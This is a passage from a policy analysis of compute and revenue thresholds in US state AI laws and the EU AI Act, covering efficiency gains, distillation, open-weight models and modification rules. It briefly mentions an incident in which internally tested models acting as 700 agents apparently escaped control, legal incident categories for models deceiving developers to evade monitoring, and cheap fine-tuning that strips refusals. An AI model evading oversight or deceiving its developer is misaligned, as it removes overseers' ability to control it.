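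- **Versions.** Epoch AI counts training runs and not releases. It treats DeepSeek-R1 as the same model as DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

The mid-2025 list had only two models above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimated range extends well below the threshold. Only the Grok-3 figure was high-precision.

Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores also tend to be too high for efficient models, because a developer with better methods gets a higher score from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to reduce this error by leaving less efficient models out of the comparison. It declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithmic progress would probably have made the estimate too high. McCandlish's remark that outsiders overestimate Claude's training compute is consistent with this kind of error.

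In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* had also projected how quickly models would pass 10^26. It extrapolated spending on the largest training run, the price of computing, the length of training runs and the number of notable models released each year, and varied the main assumptions to produce three scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
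|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The median projection was about ten models above 10^26 by 2026. The count in May 2026 was only three, and seven more would have to appear by January 2027 just to match the conservative scenario. The count and the projection are not perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI can count only publicly known models whose compute it can estimate. Growing secrecy would therefore lower the count even if training runs kept growing. McCandlish's statement supports another explanation, at least for Anthropic, which is that some companies reached the frontier with smaller training runs than the trend implied. If so, the state laws' coverage will grow more slowly than Epoch AI's projection implied.

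### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. They clean the data more carefully, adjust the training procedure, or design networks that use fewer parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does. A common rough estimate for language models is that these improvements together cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after t years it takes:

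C(t) = C₀ / 3^t

A model that needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach a given capability today is above both thresholds. The table shows how the number of operations needed for that capability changes as methods improve.

| Years from now | Compute needed | US state threshold (10^26) | EU threshold (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Below | Above |
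| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The capability drops below the state threshold after about seven and a half months and below the EU threshold after about two years and nine months. At this rate of improvement, the gap between the two dates is always about 2.1 years, because the thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The gap would be 3.3 years if efficiency only doubled each year and one year if it improved tenfold.

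Real models roughly fit this pattern. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If training efficiency triples each year, matching it in December 2024, 21 months later, should have taken about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released that month, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on standard benchmarks.

This explains why models with older capabilities can fall below a threshold, but not fully why a leading model would. Developers have usually used efficiency gains to build better models while also increasing compute. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, in line with the historical trend. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate gives about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. A Claude model below 10^26 FLOP would have used less than a seventieth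 of that.

So a leading model can be below 10^26 only if its developer also kept the final training run small compared with the trend. The company may still have used a lot of compute overall, because developers also run experiments, generate data and serve customers. The EU's rules explicitly exclude experiments that contribute only knowledge, so a company could use a lot of compute to discover a better method and then need relatively little to train a model with it. McCandlish made a similar point when he said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more compute.

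He also expects AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could advance capabilities faster without much larger training runs. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a report suggesting that AI had already sped up Anthropic's development dramatically. If such speedups raise the yearly efficiency gain, capabilities will fall below fixed thresholds sooner than the table above shows.

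### Distillation

With distillation, a developer can train one large parent model and then pass some of its abilities on to many smaller models. The EU doesn't count the parent's training compute toward each smaller model's total, and the state laws have no rule on whether to count it.

A developer with over $500 million of revenue might train a parent model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and release a smaller model distilled from it with 4 × 10^25. If the parent's training doesn't count toward the smaller model's total, California's law requires no transparency report on the model that people use. The developer must still have a framework, because the parent is a frontier model. In the EU, the released model is above the 10^25 threshold, so a developer that has signed the Code must submit a full Model Report on it.

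Companies seldom describe their training in detail, so it is unclear how many leading models depend on distillation. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, small versions of its reasoning models, were probably below even 10^25 because of their size. But low training compute does not prove that a developer used distillation. Amodei said training Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not involve a larger or more expensive model in any way, yet Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about a third of the state threshold.

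### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is different because both the EU and the states count its compute. It still contributes to the gap because it can improve a model's coding and reasoning considerably while adding little to the total training compute.

For example, pre-training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations. The developer then gives it a million problems and lets it attempt each one 32 times, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to 3.2 × 10^11 tokens. Generating the tokens and then training on all of them takes eight operations per active parameter per token:

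8 × (2 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^11) ≈ 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This adds less than 1 percent to the model's training compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 6.5 × 10^25, still well below the state threshold. A hundred times as much would bring it to 1.1 × 10^26, making the model a frontier model. Developers that greatly expand this stage may therefore exceed the threshold if they count the attempts as well as the updates. SB 53 includes computing for "reinforcement learning" but does not specify whether that covers attempts the developer discards.

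### Computation when the model runs

None of the four regimes counts inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task, although it now strongly affects what a model can do. A reasoning model works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers, and it generally does better on hard problems when it can take more steps. Running the 200-billion-parameter model from the previous example takes about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. A direct answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and an answer after 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is 6 × 10^25 operations in both cases.

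Developers can also run many copies of a model together. The Hugging Face attack involved 700 agents, and their coordination was a large part of what alarmed people. If 700 agents each generated a million tokens with the model in this example, they would use about 2.8 × 10^20 operations in total, which is less than 1/300,000 of the state threshold.

Adding inference to the total would not solve the problem. The computation behind a single dangerous task is far too small to affect a total of 10^25 or 10^26. If a law counted everything a model did for all its users, the total would mostly reflect the model's popularity. At 5 trillion tokens a day, the same model would use 10^26 operations in 50 days, whether or not any of the requests were dangerous. An evaluator would learn more by testing the model with as much reasoning and as many agents as users could give it.

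Computation at run time also makes it harder for outsiders to detect errors in a company's training compute figures. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their benchmark scores, because those scores partly reflect run-time computation. Researchers therefore lose one of their few ways to check the figures for these models, which make up a growing share of the leading models.

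### Weaker models above a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford a training run of a given size, including many who are far behind the leaders. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, a run that sets the record today would be about a hundredth the size of the record run three years later, but it would still be above any threshold it had already passed.

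In Epoch AI's median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 of those released that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Most reports filed under a 10^26 threshold would then concern models behind the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. The projection may understate the number of models, because it counts only notable ones and doesn't count further-trained versions separately.

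The EU has a partial remedy, since a provider can argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The state laws have no such procedure. Their revenue test reduces the burden on smaller companies, but a large company must publish the same transparency report for a mediocre model trained with more than 10^26 operations as for its best one.

The two errors can occur together. GPT-4's training compute exceeds the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3's does not, although DeepSeek-V3 does at least as well on standard tests. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 to keep up with the largest training runs, it would exclude even more models like the efficient ones McCandlish described. If it lowered the threshold to 10^25, it would cover about fifteen more models from the CSIS count, and Epoch AI's earlier list suggests that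 several of them date from 2023 and 2024.

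## Revenue tests and the developers they leave out

Even the developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may have to disclose little under SB 53, because most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois use the same revenue threshold.

### Duties above and below $500 million

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
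|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Published framework, reviewed every year, with changes explained within 30 days | No | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries sent to the state | No | Yes |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, and none about compliance with its framework |
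| No retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer below the revenue threshold can publish a complete transparency report without disclosing whether it tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons or what it found. The ban on false statements does little to change this, because a developer that makes no claims about catastrophic risk can't violate it.

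The penalty clause, as AGORA reproduces it, names only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but risks no fine under it. The law gives the developer's safety staff stronger remedies, whatever the company's revenue. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. The protection covers reports to the attorney general or a federal authority about catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. At a small laboratory, a worried employee may therefore be the state's best source on risks before release.

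### How the law counts revenue

The test uses gross revenue, which is income before costs. SB 53 doesn't limit this revenue to AI products or to sales in California, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count its grocery sales.

A developer must also count its affiliates' revenue. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $40 million in sales is a large frontier developer if its parent company earns $3 billion. If three companies each own a third of the laboratory and none controls it, their revenue probably doesn't count. The statute doesn't define "control", so some joint ventures could be hard to classify.

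Grok 3 shows how much the affiliate rule can matter. It was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). When xAI released it in February 2025, the company was less than two years old, and its revenue the year before had been far below $500 million. But Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, and SpaceX had billions of dollars in revenue. If SB 53 had been in force, SpaceX's revenue would probably have made xAI a large frontier developer.

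The relevant revenue is that of the preceding calendar year, so a company's legal status trails its growth.

Ordinary accounting does not count money from investors as revenue. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion in 2026, earns $5 million from a pilot contract and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $225 million, or 45 times the laboratory's revenue.

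The laboratory became a frontier developer when it began the training run, but it doesn't have to file anything then. If it releases the model in 2027, it must publish the basic transparency report. If it keeps the model in-house, it must report only critical safety incidents. It never has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, although it has trained a model at twice the state threshold and has most of its $3 billion left.

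SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues", and nonprofits usually record donations as revenue. A nonprofit laboratory that received a $1 billion gift could therefore fall in the upper tier, while a startup that raised $1 billion from shareholders stayed in the lower one.

### From no revenue test to $500 million

SB 53 was a bill about whistleblowers when the California Senate passed it on May 28, 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). In early July its author, Scott Wiener, added transparency duties for the largest AI companies, which he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

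The bill's July 8 text defined a "large developer" by compute alone. Anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have owed every duty in the bill. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Because the bill then had only one tier, a developer with revenue below $100 million would have owed nothing.

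By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. In its analysis of the September text, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators had also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments created the lower tier, so they weakened the bill for some companies and strengthened it for others.

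| Revenue of a company with a model above 10^26 | Text of July 8, 2025 | After the July committee amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | All duties | None | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | All duties | All duties | All duties |

Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the higher threshold. For a laboratory with almost no sales, the September text was stricter than July's amended text but much weaker than the July 8 text.

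The legislature added the revenue test soon after the governor's own expert group had advised against this kind of test. In a passage that the September analysis quotes, Bommasani and colleagues called generic thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". They reasoned that small organizations can build influential and risky models, and that a size test may also cover huge companies from other industries that are only trying out AI.

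SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem, because revenue matters only after a company has trained a frontier model. It still has the first problem, but the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Bommasani and colleagues use as an example, doesn't illustrate it well. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 percent of the compute needed to reach SB 53's threshold, so the law would miss it even without a revenue test.

### The power to change the test

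The July text would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from January 2027. The definition had to cover "well-resourced large developers at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced in the ordinary sense, so the attorney general could probably have included it without a new law.

The attorney general could not use this power to add developers that were poorly resourced or well behind the frontier. If the office found that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, it had to promptly send the legislature a proposal. The enacted law does not require such a proposal.

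Legislators replaced the attorney general's power with the yearly review by the California Department of Technology. The department must recommend whether and how to update the definition of a large frontier developer "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers", but only the legislature can make the change. That standard concerns a developer's resources, which the definition currently measures by revenue. According to the September analysis, the department may also recommend criteria, such as a model's capabilities, that go beyond numbers like compute or revenue.

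A revenue test does fairly well on two of the factors that the department must weigh. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and comparing that figure with $500 million is simple. Revenue is harder for outsiders to verify, because private companies seldom publish their accounts. They announce large investments far more often, so a test based on capital raised would be easier to check for the laboratories that the revenue test misses. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure filed with the California Attorney General, included more than $1 billion raised for AI development among its size criteria, along with a valuation of more than $10 billion and a threshold for research spending.

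Some lawyers expected the review to address the opposite problem, a law that covers too many developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a guard against this, since cheaper computing could bring many more developers above the 10^26 threshold. The department's recommendations are due in January 2027, and as of August 2026 the state's register of agency reports listed none in its entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

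### New York, Illinois, Michigan and the EU

New York's original $100 million spending test would have covered the laboratory with the $225 million run. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered distilled models, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The amendments replaced both provisions with California's language, so the law does not cover laboratories that its first version would have covered.

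In Illinois, the same revenue threshold also determines which developers need a yearly independent audit, so the developers with the fewest public documents are also not required to be audited.

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which legislators introduced in June 2025 but have not enacted, would use a spending test instead. It would cover a developer that spent at least $100 million on computing for its models over twelve months, including at least $5 million on a single model. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. The bill could therefore cover a company that spends heavily on several efficient models, even if none of them comes near 10^26 operations. Its weakness is that coverage depends on computing prices. If the price of a chip-hour fell to 80 cents, the run in the example would cost about $90 million, and a company with no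 other computing costs that year would no longer be covered.

The EU has no revenue test for its top tier. When the European Commission considers adding a smaller model to that tier, the criteria include the model's estimated training cost and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, but not the company's sales.

| Size test | Result for a laboratory with $5 million of revenue and a $225 million training run of 2 × 10^26 operations |
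|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: revenue above $500 million | Basic duties only |
| RAISE Act before the amendments: more than $100 million of computing | Full duties |
| Michigan's bill: $100 million of computing in a year | Full duties |
| EU: none | Full duties if it places the model on the EU market |

### Laboratories with capital and little revenue

Several real companies resemble the one in the example. For duties that apply in 2026, the year that counts is 2025, and three American laboratories stand out:

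- **Safe Superintelligence**, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It had nothing on sale that year and had said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence.
- **Thinking Machines Lab**, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. It launched its first product, a service for fine-tuning other companies' open-weight models, that October.
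- **Reflection AI**, which former Google DeepMind researchers founded, raised about $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models at the frontier.

All three almost certainly had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025. Unless one of them has an affiliate with large sales, none is a large frontier developer in 2026. Their status in 2027 will depend on their 2026 revenue, which is not public.

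It is much less clear whether they are frontier developers. None appears to have published a training compute figure above 10^26 for a model of its own. They could afford a training run of that size, since $2 billion would pay for about 18 of them at the illustrative price. But a laboratory can also spend its money on staff and thousands of small experiments, and the amount it raised doesn't show how it spent the money.

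Nobody can currently count how many frontier developers the revenue test excuses from the heavier duties, and the state laws won't change that. A frontier developer below the revenue line doesn't have to register or tell anyone that it has trained a frontier model, and New York's future list of developers will include only large ones. A state learns of a smaller developer when the developer releases a model or reports an incident, or when an employee comes forward.

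### Arguments over the test

Supporters mostly defend the test as a way to spare smaller companies the cost of compliance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a law for the largest developers that avoids burdening smaller companies and less capable systems. Anthropic argued to the legislature that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

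That is a good reason to exempt most startups, but the compute threshold already exempts them. The revenue test helps only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26, and they can afford some compliance work. Ten people paid $400,000 each to write a laboratory's framework and assess its risks would cost $4 million, less than 2 percent of the cost of the $225 million training run. The large companies don't seem to find the duties heavy either. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois bill as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous.

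Competition is a better argument for the exemption. Fixed costs burden new companies more than established ones, and a law that made it harder to challenge the leaders could leave fewer developers. But competition also creates a problem for the exemption. Anthropic warned that without legal duties, laboratories might cut back their safety disclosures to keep up with rivals, and a developer with revenue below $500 million can still do this.

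The revenue test may also exclude few developers for now. Epoch AI's data showed only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, and the best-known leading models come from companies with large sales. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited reach, provided California keeps its definition of the frontier current. Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

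The main objection is that revenue measures sales, and a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told legislators that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They overstated the exemption by describing the September text as covering only companies with at least $500 million in revenue and ignoring the lower tier. Many of the largest technology companies belong to these groups and would have gained if smaller rivals had shared the burden, but neither that interest nor the overstatement makes the objection wrong.

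Revenue is a reasonable proxy for some risks, because a company with large sales usually has many users, and more users means more chances for misuse. The proxy can fail even for misuse, since a free model may have millions of users and earn nothing. Revenue is a poor guide to the risk that someone steals a model's weights or that a model escapes its developer's control during testing. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and a laboratory with no customers could run the same test.

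History also suggests that developers build highly capable models before they earn much from them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its revenue that year was reportedly about $28 million. Today's state laws would not have covered GPT-4 because it was trained with only a fifth of the compute in their threshold. But even with a lower compute threshold, a $500 million revenue test would have excused OpenAI from publishing its risk assessments when it released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, in March 2023.

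California may be moving away from such distinctions. The recommendations its governor announced in November 2026 include baseline standards for all AI developers, but it is unclear from the announcement whether small companies would have the same reporting duties as large ones.

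## Open-weight models, modified models and developers abroad

Reflection AI, one of the laboratories with plenty of capital and little revenue, is building open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, run it on their own computers and change it. The developer can't recall the copies and often doesn't know what people do with them. This is a problem for transparency laws because most of the information they require comes from developers. The EU exempts some open-weight models from part of its rules. California, New York and Illinois have no such exemption, but most open-weight models probably fall outside their laws for other reasons.

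### The EU's open-source exemption

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts some providers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. The European Commission's *Article 53* shows that this exemption remained in place after the July 2026 amendments. A separate article excuses providers of such models based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

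The copyright policy and the public summary of training content remain compulsory. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer complied with copyright law.

| EU duty | Qualifying open model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
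| Technical documentation for regulators, including test results | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

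Many open-weight models don't qualify, because the license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A license fails if it limits the model to research, forbids redistribution, requires a separate license for some commercial uses, or imposes extra terms once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 fails on the last point, because any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate license.

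Some conditions are acceptable. A provider can require credit, insist that people share modified versions on the same terms, and verify users' identities if the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

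The provider also can't charge for the model, and the European Commission interprets charging broadly. A model loses the exemption if it is free for academics but not for businesses, if users have to buy support to get access, or if the provider offers it only on its own website and shows paid advertisements there. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment too, unless the provider needs the data purely for security. Optional paid services are allowed, including premium versions with more features. So a laboratory can apparently publish a model's weights, sell access to that model on its own servers and keep the exemption.

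The information published about an exempt model must cover its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other software. The provider doesn't have to include the results of any safety test.

### Why the exemption depends on 10^25

A model with systemic risk doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if its license is fully open. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, so open models currently lose the exemption only if their training compute exceeds that threshold.

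Suppose a laboratory trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 operations. The laboratory needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. If it then adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25. The laboratory takes on the heavier duties and must prepare all the documentation it could previously skip. The provider of a closed model would also take on duties at this point, but would already have the technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office.

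Regulators would therefore lose more information about open models than about closed ones if the Commission raised the threshold. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, a closed model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would still need technical documentation, while an open model trained with the same amount of compute and released under a qualifying license would not. A provider can also remove a single model from the top tier by persuading the Commission that it isn't among the most advanced. If that model is open, it would presumably regain the exemption.

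Distillation adds to the problem because the EU does not count the parent model's training compute. An open model can inherit abilities from a parent far above the threshold and still qualify.

### No exemption in the state laws

The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains no exemption for open models. It mentions open source only once, where it requires the California Department of Technology to consult "the open-source community" during its yearly review. Deployment includes letting others modify and copy a model, so publishing weights clearly counts, and a frontier developer that releases open weights must publish a transparency report like any other.

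The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts only academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and two research bodies linked to the state's Empire AI computing project. It has no exemption for open models. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, which predates the version the governor signed, also has none.

Most open-weight models with a known compute total, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, fall below these laws' compute thresholds. Under the revenue test, a laboratory like Reflection AI would be exempt from most of the duties even if it released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foreign developer may be within the law's scope, but a state may have difficulty enforcing the law against it.

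An open model above the state threshold would also fit poorly with some of the duties. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights", which no longer include the model once it is public. The incident categories have similar problems:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or unauthorized modification of them, can be a critical safety incident if someone is hurt. With an open license, access and modification are normally authorized.
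- Deception counts only when the model deceives "the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. A downloaded copy that deceives the person running it doesn't fit.
- Loss of control that causes death or injury still counts, and so does harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. But the developer has to discover the incident before the deadline for reporting it begins, and the copy may be on a stranger's computer.

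In all three states, members of the public can report critical safety incidents, which could help with incidents the developer never hears about. But nobody outside the developer has to report incidents, and officials don't have to review the public's reports.

New York's governor recognized part of the problem in her signing memo for the RAISE Act. The memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer "describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model. The amending bill that legislators introduced in January 2026 has no such clause, but it does allow a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

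### The EU's one-third rule for modified models

People who download an open model often train it further. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. This rule applies only to other companies. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that anything the original provider does to its own model is part of the same model's lifecycle.

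For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original 3.8 × 10^25 operations is about 1.3 × 10^25. The number of parameters stays the same, so a modifier would have to train the model on roughly a third as much text as Meta used, or 5.2 trillion tokens. At the illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14 million.

| Illustrative modification of Llama 3.1 405B | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original compute | Above one third? |
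|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 short examples that teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests | 10 million | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.00006% | No |
| Specializing it in one scientific field | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.06% | No |
| Extensive further training | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 6% | No |
| Training on the scale of a new model | 6 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes |

The example in the first row would take about 14 chip-hours, yet it could matter more for safety than training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Compute measures how much training someone added, which is a poor indicator of whether they removed a safeguard. The European Commission tells companies that they become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the one-third compute threshold. The Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, could cover a modification like the one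 in the example, but a developer relying on the numerical rule would have no reason to think so.

If a modifier exceeds the threshold, its duties cover only the modification, so it documents its changes and the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That implies that the original provider should consider smaller modifications in its own risk assessment, but it doesn't have to make one if its model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

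The rule can also leave a model above the EU threshold with nobody responsible for the heavier duties. Suppose a laboratory releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the second company used only 22 percent as much compute as the original, so under the numerical test it isn't a provider. The laboratory's original model was below the threshold, and the laboratory didn't make the change. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Several companies modifying a model in turn could produce the same result with a smaller original, since the rule applies to each modification separately.

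If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the European Commission sets a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 operations if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. For a model that actually took 5 × 10^24, the fixed limit is about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 50 times lower than the limit for someone who knew the true figure. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore cause customers who modify its model to count as providers.

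The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed the one-third limit, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on further training. It chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed limit, someone who modified a large model would have become a provider sooner than someone who made the same change to a small one.

### Fine-tuning by others under state law

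SB 53 includes in a model's compute total any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't specify whether the preceding model can be another developer's. If a startup downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 more, the combined total is about twice the state threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model.

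The startup is still probably not a frontier developer. In AGORA's text, that term covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the startup used only a ten-thousandth of that amount. If the model's total computing power counted, everyone who adjusts a large open model at home would be a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended. New York uses the same definition. Illinois leaves out the phrase about what the person has used, so a state official there could argue slightly more easily that the total counts.

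Companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm doesn't list fine-tuning among these activities.

A company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model may, however, have to publish a transparency report when it modifies and deploys another developer's model. SB 53 requires a report when a frontier developer deploys a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", and the statute doesn't limit this to models the company built itself.

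New York dropped a distillation provision from the RAISE Act that would have covered some models derived from existing ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it applied to developers that spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one.

### Why nobody counts the copies

None of these laws requires anyone to report how many altered copies of an open model exist, and the original developer has no way of knowing. Under the EU guidelines, the provider is the developer that uploaded the model, not the website that hosts the files. A person who downloads the weights has no duty to tell anyone, and neither does a company that modifies them using less than a third of the compute used to train the original.

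Suppose 1,000 companies download DeepSeek-V3 and each fine-tunes it with 10^21 operations. The limit is a third of the original compute, or about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, so each company uses about a thousandth of it. The law requires no record on any of the 1,000 models they produce. Some of these models might translate legal documents, and others might help criminals write malicious software.

Public websites give a partial count of a model's copies and modified versions. Hugging Face shows how often people have downloaded a model and lists modified versions that people have uploaded and labeled. It can't show private copies, and someone who has altered a model for a crime is unlikely to publish it.

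### Developers outside the EU and the United States

According to the European Commission, a foreign laboratory can come under EU law by uploading a model to a public repository where Europeans can download it. The upload must be part of a commercial activity, but the model can be free of charge. A company in Beijing that posts weights on Hugging Face to promote its paid services would therefore be a provider under the AI Act.

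The laboratory can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU, as Tencent does in its license for the Hunyuan models. If a European company builds such a model into a product anyway, it becomes the model's provider and would have to document a training process that it didn't carry out and probably knows little about.

The exemption from appointing an EU representative matters most for foreign laboratories. A Chinese developer must appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact if its model is closed, but not if the model is open and was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

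The state laws are similarly broad on paper. They cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes this as effectively any major frontier developer in the world. In New York, a model seems to be covered if a downloaded copy runs on a server in Manhattan, even if its developer has never done business in the state. The developer abroad would still have the reporting duties, not the company running the server.

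Enforcement would be difficult. An attorney general would have to convince a court that the court has authority over the foreign company, which is easier if the company sells access to Californians than if it only posted files online. The state would then have to collect a penalty from a company that might have no assets in the United States.

The European Commission has stronger tools. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the provider to withdraw a model from the market. An order to withdraw a closed model could end European access. For an open model, the provider could take down its official download page, but the copies people already had would keep working.

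### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max

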